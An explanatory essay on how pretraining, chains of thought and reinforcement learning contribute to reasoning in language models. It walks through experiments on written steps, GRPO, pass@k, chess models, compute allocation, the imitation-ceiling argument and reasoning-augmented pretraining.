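Researchers let four reasoning models finish their chains of thought on real mathematics problems, then replaced the chains with filler and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 points, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME. Shuffling the chain's sentences did almost no harm, but shuffling its tokens was as harmful as erasing it, even though the answer often still appeared among the shuffled tokens. After erasure, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest solved the most, so extra size does seem to add some reasoning within a single pass. But the ceiling for these benchmarks is unknown,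 and the models had trained to rely on their chains, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much depth the problems need.

### Five benchmarks with and without written steps

Kurtulush ran a simpler test on three models that had no special reasoning training: Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each model answered the same questions twice, first with room for little more than the answer, usually 32 tokens, and then with up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems that take two to eight steps), MATH (competition problems) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions). The table shows accuracy without and then with written steps.

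| Benchmark | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23% → 91% | 14% → 74% | 40% → 94% |
| MATH | 17% → 84% | 5% → 63% | 32% → 87% |
| MMLU | 74% → 79% | 69% → 71% | 82% → 84% |
| ARC | 91% → 91% | 82% → 86% | 95% → 95% |
| HumanEval | 74% → 46% | 52% → 61% | 62% → 85% |

Writing out steps raised the mathematics scores by 54 to 68 points, but it raised scores on MMLU and ARC, which mostly test knowledge, by at most 5. Before collecting most of the data, Kurtulush registered a prediction that written steps would make no difference or do harm on those two tests, and then found no significant harm. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, is less informative because the models needed up to 256 tokens just to write the code. Kurtulush has no explanation for the smallest model's 29-point fall on HumanEval.

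Without written reasoning, accuracy also fell as problems required more steps. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 54% of GSM8K problems with one step, 18% of those with four to six and 7% of those with seven or more. With written reasoning, it solved over 90% in every group. The last group has only 14 problems, but MATH showed a similar decline, from 46% to 15%. This suggests that longer problems were not harder only because of their wording or the knowledge they required, since accuracy should then have fallen sharply with written reasoning too.

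Kurtulush cautions that the step counts are rough, since those for MATH come from counting equations. MMLU and ARC appear all over the internet, so high scores without reasoning may partly reflect memorised answers, which would leave little for written steps to improve. The models may have seen GSM8K too, but when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in its problems, writing out steps still added 60 to 65 points. Writing also gives a model more computation of every kind, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of recording intermediate results. The filler test by He and colleagues helps separate them. Filler as long as the chain gives a model more tokens to process but no intermediate results, and it didn't preserve accuracy.

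When the two Qwen models answered without written steps, extra size improved mathematics at least as much as knowledge. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised log-odds by 0.8 on both mathematics tests and, after correction for guessing, by 0.5 on MMLU. Letting the smaller model write out its steps raised its log-odds by 3.5 on GSM8K and 3.3 on MATH, about four times as much as the extra size had. When both models could write out their steps, the larger one's lead shrank to 0.4 on GSM8K and 0.2 on MATH, although both were close to the maximum score on GSM8K.

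A 64-layer model often failed seven-step problems, but it should have had enough layers if each step took only a few. This may be because, as the previous section described, a model can store a fact in earlier layers than the ones where it needs to use that fact. The same problem could explain why Llama 3's compositionality gap stopped shrinking between 70 and 405 billion parameters, even though the larger model had 46 more layers. Extra layers help little if a model hasn't learned to use them, so training matters as well as depth.

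### How little inference adds to the loss

As an earlier example showed, even perfect mastery of rare calculations barely lowers a model's average loss. Small improvements elsewhere can easily lower it as much. Suppose that 5 tokens in every 1,000 depend on inference and that a model raises the probability of each of them from 0.5 to 0.9. The loss on each falls by ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 nats, so the average falls by

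(5/1,000) × 0.59 ≈ 0.003 nats per token

If the average loss is 2 nats, that is a reduction of 0.15%. On the scaling curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, about 3% more compute would lower the loss by the same amount. Making each of the other 995 tokens 0.3% more probable, for example from 0.5000 to 0.5015, would have the same effect. A model could achieve that with slightly better guesses about style, spelling and names.

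Training still computes an adjustment for each of the five tokens, and a badly predicted token produces a large one. But tokens that depend on inference are rare, and what the model learns from them has to share a limited number of parameters with everything else it learns.

The share of such tokens also depends on the developer's choice of data. Meta's final data mix for Llama 3 was about 25% mathematical and reasoning text and 17% code. Most tokens in a mathematics text are still ordinary wording, but if this mix raised the share that depends on inference tenfold, the same improvement would be worth about a third more compute. Meta also tried ending the pretraining of its 8-billion-parameter model with practice problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. Its scores rose by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, though some of that gain may only reflect familiarity with how the problems are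 posed. The same treatment made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the larger model had already learned from the general mix what the small model needed concentrated practice to learn.

### The order in which models learn skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) base a theory of scaling on the idea that models learn rare skills late. They assume that prediction relies on many separate units of knowledge or skill, called quanta, such as a fact or a method of addition. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th quantum is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), then a model that has learned the first n has an avoidable loss proportional to n^−α. If every quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, a model with 3.2 times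 the parameters can hold 3.2 times as many quanta. The researchers measured an exponent of 0.083 on the Pythia models. At that value, this large increase in knowledge and skill lowers the avoidable loss by only 9%.

Under the theory, a model should learn a general pattern of inference earlier than a fact like someone's birthday, because the pattern is useful in far more places. But a skill that combines several steps can't be useful more often than its rarest step, so a model should learn long combinations late. If most of the other rare quanta are facts, which seems likely, a larger run would mostly add facts. Michaud and colleagues didn't count how many of the quanta are facts.

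Michaud and colleagues' best evidence comes from an artificial dataset with 500 small tasks of widely different frequency. In each task, a network had to decide whether the sum of three particular binary digits was odd. As networks and datasets grew, the networks mastered the tasks roughly in order of frequency. Performance on each task improved suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. In a sample of about 10 million tokens of real text, the Pythia models' predictions of most individual tokens improved gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several quanta contribute to each of those tokens, but they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also say that skills may build on one another, although their theory treats them as independent.

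Later research addressed that second weakness. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the theory with a "domino" model, in which learning one skill allows the next to begin. The original theory predicts fairly accurately how loss falls with parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. The domino model seems to predict the relation between these two trends better, though it fails in other cases. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a finding that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Learning tasks in order of frequency would also produce that order, so the finding fits both accounts.

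*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to developers who run short of new text and repeat what they have. Under the theory, a model can learn a skill only if the original dataset contains a minimum number of tokens that use it, and repeating the dataset doesn't add rare skills. If few texts show how to solve a difficult kind of problem, a larger model trained on the same dataset may never learn to solve it.

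### GPT-4.5 could write out steps too

The limit on serial depth applies to answers a model gives immediately, but GPT-4.5 could reason in writing. It almost certainly did so on AIME, where it scored 37%. Those problems seem to require written reasoning, since Qwen3-32B solved none of them when the tokens in its chain of thought were shuffled. Each token GPT-4.5 wrote gave it another pass through its layers, as it would for a reasoning model, so a shortage of layers can't explain why o3-mini scored higher, at 87%.

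The training objective is a better explanation for that difference. Published solutions usually leave out false starts and checks, so pretraining gives a model little practice in working through a hard problem at length. Even when the text includes such work, the loss gives a crucial inference no more weight than a choice between two synonyms. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards a chain of reasoning for reaching the right answer, so the few tokens the answer depends on can determine the whole reward.

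Extra pretraining can also improve written reasoning without adding depth, by making each step more reliable. As with multi-hop questions, small gains per step compound over a long chain. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, a model with 95% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a chain of about 14 steps correctly. Raising its accuracy to 98% increases that length to about 34 steps.

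## Do larger base models gain more from reasoning training?

o3-mini's lead over GPT-4.5 in mathematics might mean only that GPT-4.5 lacked reasoning training. On this view, a larger pretraining run does add potential for reasoning, but the potential stays hidden until reinforcement learning brings it out. Experiments support part of this. Base models with more pretraining score higher after reasoning training, and they usually improve faster during it. In language models, however, the advantage of size seems to level off beyond about 32 billion parameters, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5.

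### Learning from right and wrong answers

The checkable problems used in reasoning training include mathematics problems with known results and programming tasks with tests. In a widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then calculates

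advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those of the others less probable. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody has to write a solution or mark the individual steps.

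If all eight attempts at a problem fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better final results when they left such problems out of each update.

This gives one reason to expect a better base model to learn faster. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of its groups of 16 attempts will contain a success to learn from. If more pretraining raises its success rate to just 5%, 56% of the groups will.

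### One attempt or many

Researchers measure the effect of this training in two ways. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, averaged over many tries. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p each time,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a model's chances of solving each problem on a two-problem test might change during training as follows.

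| | Problem A | Problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The base model could solve both problems given enough attempts, but after reasoning training it can solve only the first. Someone who asks each question once would still see a large improvement from the training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1) on all six mathematics benchmarks, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.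 On one benchmark, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Results were similar for programming and for mathematics with images.

In a training run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The base model could solve almost all the AIME problems that its trained version could solve. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to a trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. These solutions were much like the ones the base model tended to write, though two problems are very few.

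"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Distillation, in which a model trains on chains of thought from a stronger one, did more than this in the paper's tests. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

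If Yue and colleagues are right that the base model limits what later training can bring out, pretraining matters more for reasoning than GPT-4.5's scores suggest. GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the AIME problems, but that figure doesn't show how many it would have solved at least once in several hundred attempts.

### Is the training only sharpening?

When k is large, pass@k can count lucky guesses as solutions. AIME answers run only from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would solve 64% of the problems, and 128 would solve 12%. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the problems that the models solved least often. Their base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, the set of school word problems, and to five of six from AIME, leaving aside one unclear case. Lucky guesses also can't explain the programming results, since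 a random program hardly ever passes all its tests.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the measure is at fault. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and had another language model judge the reasoning. By this standard, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did better after reinforcement learning than before at every k up to 1,024. If the judge was reliable, the trained model could reach the answer through correct reasoning on some problems where the base model hardly ever could. That would contradict Yue and colleagues, but the evidence comes mainly from one pair of models and depends on a judge with only 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand.

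Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding right answers tends to reward right reasoning, assuming that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. If 20% of a model's chains are sound, and it answers correctly after 90% of sound chains and 10% of flawed ones, the average advantage is +1.46 for sound chains and −0.36 for flawed ones. Training therefore makes sound chains more common, even though the checker only evaluates the final answer. This doesn't fully answer Yue and colleagues, because sharpening would also make sound chains more common, and a chain that the model never writes can't earn a reward.

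The training method may also limit the gains. Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to scores during reinforcement learning to estimate the ceiling each run was approaching. Computing the last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same base model. Allowing longer chains of thought also raised it. In ProRL, an earlier project they describe, unusually long training on a mix of tasks gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model solution strategies that its base model lacked. Yue and colleagues found little difference among six reinforcement learning algorithms, but they leave open whether much longer training would eventually take a model past its base.

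### Chess from pretraining to reinforcement learning

None of these experiments varied the amount of pretraining, which would be extremely expensive with large language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied it in models trained on chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. These models had the same basic design as a language model but a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and each move took four tokens.

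The training had three stages:

- In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next move in games that people had played on the website Lichess. Shen and colleagues used 10 model sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and 11 compute budgets, from 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
- In fine-tuning, the models learned to write a chain of thought before choosing a move. The chain listed several ways the game might continue, all of them in chess moves rather than words. A pretrained model had generated these continuations, and a chess engine or similar checker picked the best one as the answer.
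- In reinforcement learning, the models tried to solve chess puzzles and earned a reward only if every move was right.

Reinforcement learning took too much compute to repeat for every combination, so the main analysis covers 36 runs with four model sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), each starting from a different amount of pretraining.

When Shen and colleagues compared the models after equal amounts of reinforcement learning, those with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles in one attempt. The absolute rank correlation between loss and score rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning to 0.99 at 10²⁰. Loss predicted scores less closely before reinforcement learning, so reasoning training made the differences from pretraining clearer.

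A higher final score could simply reflect a better start. To separate the two, Shen and colleagues fitted the formula

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / 10²⁰)

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The first part gives the score at 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The second part, g, gives the number of points that each tenfold increase in that compute adds, which comes closest to answering whether a better base model gains more.

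Larger base models do gain more from reasoning training, but the amount of pretraining text matters more than the number of parameters. Shen and colleagues refitted the formula four times, leaving out one model size each time. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning brought an extra 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points with ten times as much pretraining text, and an extra 0.4 to 1.4 points with ten times as many parameters. These figures come from puzzles of medium difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the best models soon approached a perfect score, so they had little left to gain.

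The 20-million-parameter models trained long enough for their performance ceilings to be estimated. These ranged from 12% to 47%, and pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation. More pretraining therefore raised the ceiling for models of the same size.

Shen and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When compute was scarce, it was best to spend nearly all of it on pretraining, because a weak model learned little from the puzzles. As the budget for the 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. Their formula gives a share that also rises with model size, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

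### What changed in the chess models

With 16 attempts per puzzle, the results were closer to what Yue and colleagues describe. Reinforcement learning improved the smallest model but did almost nothing for the larger ones, and sometimes made them slightly worse. Extra pretraining often helped more than reinforcement learning did.

Because a chess position has few legal moves, Shen and colleagues could follow the probability of each one. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard ones, it also brought some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, while strengthening more of the wrong moves the model already favoured. Together, these changes explain why a model can improve when given one attempt but not when given 16.

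The rise of improbable moves is weaker evidence than Shen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen what the model can already do. A move with a probability of just under 5% would turn up in more than half of all sets of 16 attempts, so the model could already find it. Moves that started at a far lower probability would be better evidence of discovery, but the 5% threshold groups them with moves like this one. The starting point was also the fine-tuned model rather than the base model, and the fine-tuned model had already practised writing chains of thought.

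The analysis of the chains of thought is more relevant to multi-step reasoning. In two models examined closely, with 20 and 50 million parameters, training improved both the moves they considered and their choice among them. The models considered more alternatives but looked hardly any further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. Reinforcement learning had improved their choice among short lines of play more than their ability to work through long ones.

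### How far does chess carry over?

In one way, chess makes pretraining look better than ordinary text would. Every token of a chess game belongs to a move, so a model can hardly predict the games better without learning something about chess. Few tokens in web text depend on inference, so the same fall in loss could improve reasoning much less.

Extra text also lowers the loss much faster in chess than in language, which may partly explain why it mattered more than extra parameters in chess. The exponent for the amount of text was about 0.28 for language in the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, while Shen and colleagues measured 0.68 for chess. Shen and colleagues warn against using their numbers as predictions for language models, since chess puzzles have exact answers and need no knowledge of the world. The formula is also less reliable for larger models. When they fitted it without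 the 680-million-parameter model, its predictions for that model were off by about 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the others.

Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment with text. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly about mathematics, and saved 14 versions of it along the way. They gave each version the same fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Versions with more pretraining scored higher afterwards and improved faster. But the experiment varied only the amount of text. Because most of that text was on the subject being tested, the results don't show what effect another hundred billion tokens of general web pages would have.

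For the effect of size, the best evidence comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They applied reinforcement learning to the Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and share one design, using about 50,000 mathematics problems. They describe the results with the formula

log(error rate) = −k(N) × log(X) + E(N)

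where X is the amount of compute or data used for reinforcement learning and k is the rate at which a model of size N learns. At k = 0.05, for example, ten times the training would remove 11% of a model's errors, and at k = 0.1 it would remove 21%.

Larger models had a higher k, so they removed a greater share of their errors with the same increase in training. But k approached a maximum:

k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

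A model with N₀ parameters learns at half the maximum rate K, a model four times as large learns at 80% of K, and one nine times as large learns at 90%. In the experiments, the benefit of extra size began to fade at around 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one for a given amount of compute, because each step used less compute, so the smaller model could take more steps. Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters followed the same kind of curve, but with lower accuracy.

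Larger models did not generalize more broadly from the training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests, from school problems to AIME, but brought only small gains in programming and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

Khatri and colleagues found a larger advantage for a bigger model, but they compared only two models, a dense one with 8 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters and many more in total. Scout's projected performance ceiling was much higher, and it surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The two models also differ in design and probably in pretraining data, so size may not explain the whole advantage.

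The kind of training text probably matters too. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems whose steps the researchers could fully control. With the same total compute, adding mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems. Models could extend their reasoning to rare kinds of context only if pretraining had included at least a few examples of those contexts.

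These studies make it likely that GPT-4.5 would have scored well above 37% on AIME after reasoning training, and probably above a smaller model with the same training. They give less reason to expect an unusually large improvement. By most guesses, GPT-4.5 was well past the size at which Tan and colleagues saw the benefit fade, although a curve fitted to Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters may not hold for a model with trillions.

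### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5, which Epoch AI attributes to how little compute reasoning training needed at first. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning training methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. At a ratio of 100 to 1, tripling post-training adds 2% to total compute, while tripling pretraining adds 198%.

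Epoch AI estimates that reasoning-focused post-training allowed developers to cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustrative example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of this post-training could match GPT-4.5 at about a ninth of the cost. Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate from limited data and says the saving depends on the benchmark.

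DeepSeek's published figures suggest that reasoning training took little compute compared with pretraining. According to Khatri and colleagues, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. They also report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Epoch AI estimates that o3 still used less than three times GPT-4's total training compute, so most of its progress in reasoning probably did not come from a much larger pretraining run.

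OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training. It was short of time and chips, and Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning requires the model to write a huge number of attempts, which takes more compute with a bigger model, and that good practice problems take time to produce. None of these obstacles implies that the training would have failed.

"Less training compute" refers only to the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A large model may also write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the larger model's compute should count towards the smaller model's total. If GPT-5 learned from a larger model's output, a method called distillation,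 then part of its ability came from a larger pretraining run. Distillation is also the method that took a model beyond the limits of its base in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

The tenfold saving applies to tasks such as coding and search, on which Epoch AI says GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5. GPT-5's factual recall score can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's because it comes from SimpleQA Verified, but on the original SimpleQA, o1 scored 15 points below GPT-4.5 despite its reasoning training. That training evidently made up for a smaller pretraining run much better in mathematics than in recall.

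### Newer and possibly larger models

Epoch AI expected the trend towards smaller runs to be brief. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would equal pretraining after eight months, and any further increase would be as expensive as enlarging the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of good text or practice problems.

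OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the prediction remains unconfirmed. As of October 2026, the training compute of Astra, the earlier GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos was not public, so claims that any of them used a much larger pretraining run are guesses, even if plausible.

The scores of GPT-5.5 and Mythos don't show whether larger base models gain more from reasoning training. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 51.7% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 35.4% on the fourth and hardest tier. Britain's AI Security Institute measured average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for an early version of Mythos on its expert-level cybersecurity tasks. The standard errors were 8.0 and 8.7 points, so this difference doesn't show that either model is better. These are strong results on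 tasks with many dependent steps, but a bigger base model, more reinforcement learning or better data could each have produced them.

Estimates of model size based on factual recall don't help either. Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 assumes that a model that recalls more facts is larger, so using it to show that a larger model recalls more facts would be circular. It also doesn't measure how much text or reinforcement learning the model received.

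## Does the pattern fit an imitation ceiling?

The imitation ceiling is the claim that a model trained on human text can't greatly exceed the ability shown in that text. It would explain GPT-4.5's reputation even if storage, layers and missing training played no part. The simplest version of the claim fits the evidence badly, because GPT-4.5 seemed weakest in mathematics, where it was still far below the best human writing. A better version starts from the fact that people seldom write down how they reached their conclusions. Experiments support this version well, but they suggest that the problem is a gap in the training text that developers can partly fill.

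### The argument in four steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. Pretraining adjusts a model only to predict text, and people wrote most of that text.
2. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people continue a text in each possible way.
3. The text shows human ability and nothing higher.
4. As the loss nears its minimum, the model's ability therefore nears human ability, and the gains from further pretraining fade.

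The second step means that training can penalise a model for being right. Suppose that 70% of the people who write out a certain sum get it right and 30% all make the same mistake. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of

−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61 nats

A model that is better at arithmetic and gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39 nats, because its loss on each wrong answer in the text rises to 4.6 nats. Training would push this model back towards making mistakes.

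Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a general version of this. They assume a group of experts, each equally likely to have answered any given question, and a model with unlimited data that reproduces the mix of their answers exactly. The model's score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. The proof also assumes that the model answers by drawing at random from its probabilities, which real models don't have to do.

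### Where GPT-4.5 stood

If an imitation ceiling held GPT-4.5 back, its gains should have faded first on the tasks where it was closest to human level. In OpenAI's tests, it solved only 11 of the 30 AIME problems. People have published correct solutions to decades of similar problems, and a model that matched that writing would solve nearly all of them. GPT-4.5's gains on AIME had not begun to fade either, since they were larger in log-odds than its gains on any of the other four benchmarks. The ceiling is also unlikely to be as low as the level of a typical contestant, because contestants' failed attempts rarely get published and most of what a model reads about competition mathematics is finished solutions.

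Recall raises the opposite difficulty. *Process vs. Product*, a blog post written when GPT-4 was ChatGPT's most advanced model, already called ChatGPT "superhuman in its breadth of knowledge". If the ceiling were at the level of one well-read person, recall should have stalled before GPT-4.5, but GPT-4.5 scored far higher than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. If the ceiling is everything people have written, recall still had room to improve, but so did mathematics.

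An imitation ceiling could explain why recall would outpace reasoning only if all authors combined set the ceiling for facts and a single author set the ceiling for reasoning. This is reasonable because facts from different authors add up more easily than their skill does. But it doesn't explain why GPT-4.5 solved only 11 of 30 AIME problems, since a single good author can solve far more. GPT-4.5 also fell well short of human text on facts, failing more than a third of the SimpleQA questions, nearly all of which models can answer with a web search.

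### Steps that people leave out

The stronger version of the argument applies even to models that aren't near human level. According to *Process vs. Product*, models train on books and working code, but not on the writing, editing and debugging that produced them. GPT-4 had probably trained on the Sherlock Holmes stories, but not on any record of how Arthur Conan Doyle devised the plots. The post compares this with teaching long multiplication. Teachers show children a procedure and have them practise it, because a list of results such as 3,523 × 5,573 = 19,633,679 would teach them very little. GPT-4 failed to calculate that product in ten attempts.

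On this view, a larger run gives a model more conclusions but few of the steps behind them. Recall improves because a model needs only the conclusion to answer a question of fact, but reasoning lags behind because hard problems also require the steps. Many people saw this pattern in GPT-4.5.

Some records of work in progress do exist. The post describes a Google coding tool that learned from the sequence of edits programmers had made, rather than from finished code. Starting with an empty file, it wrote a working skeleton and then added functions one at a time, much as a programmer would. But if a programmer had stopped to think for five minutes, the record of edits didn't include any of that thinking.

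### How much method does ordinary text contain?

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the documents that models rely on when they reason. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

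The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted slightly more in training. For every question, they ranked all 5 million documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer.

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
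| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found results of intermediate steps elsewhere in the sample, in documents that had little influence, so the absence of answers from the data does not alone explain the low figures for mathematics.

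The influential documents for mathematics questions often showed how to do the calculation. Code or formulas for finding a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Each factual question mostly had its own set of influential documents.

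Prediction evidently teaches methods, at least those that people write down in full. The slope formula, for example, is in many textbooks and programs. But published solutions to hard competition problems usually leave out the false starts. The study by Ruis and colleagues can't show how models learn to search for a solution, because it included only tasks on which the models were at least 80% accurate.

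Their sample of 2.5 billion tokens was also a small part of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents it missed. They consider this unlikely because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant, and similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning mostly didn't show the same shared influence. They also left out fine-tuning and the attention parts of the network.

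The findings suggest how more text could add facts faster than reasoning even if there is no imitation ceiling. Once a model can calculate slopes reliably, another thousand pages about slopes will change little, whereas each new fact needs pages of its own. Ruis and colleagues didn't vary the amount of text, so this is an inference from their results.

### Writing the missing steps into the text

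If missing steps in the training text limit reasoning, adding them should help. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) describe web text as the compressed outcome of a longer thought process. They had GPT-4o mini add the missing background and reasoning between passages of mathematical web pages, then continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the expanded text. The model scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7% after training on the same amount of original text and 19.4% after training on step-by-step paraphrases of the pages.

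In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea from the start of pretraining. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One was trained on only the original documents. The other was trained on documents that were each followed by an expert-style analysis written by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so its 100 billion tokens covered about a third as many documents. The table also includes Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size.

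| Training text | Tokens | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 100 billion | 19.2% | 9.1% | 26.2% |
| Documents with added reasoning | 100 billion | 50.1% | 21.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 47.0% | 14.1% | 57.6% |

Llama, trained on 150 times as much text as the model with added reasoning, scored 11 points higher on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, but no higher in mathematics. The unwritten-steps argument predicts this result, although the comparison somewhat favours the smaller run because its data included a large collection of mathematical web pages. The first two rows avoid this problem because both models used the same sources. Added reasoning also raised MMLU scores substantially, from about chance level, so it helped with more than multi-step problems.

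Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned both 8-billion-parameter models on the same 350,000 examples of written reasoning. The model pretrained only on original documents solved 1.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, and the other solved 35.2%, close to GPT-4.5's score. Each model took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to pretrain by the formula C = 6ND, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimates for GPT-4.5. That figure excludes the compute used for the models that generated the reasoning.

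Those other models are the main weakness of this evidence. Qwen3-8B could already reason well, so the improvement may have come partly from distillation, with the text it wrote passing on abilities from its own training. Wang and colleagues also compared two writer models when continuing the pretraining of a Llama model. The one with 1.5 billion parameters worked at least as well on most tests as the one with 7 billion, so a stronger writer model isn't always better. But both had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so this result doesn't rule out distillation.

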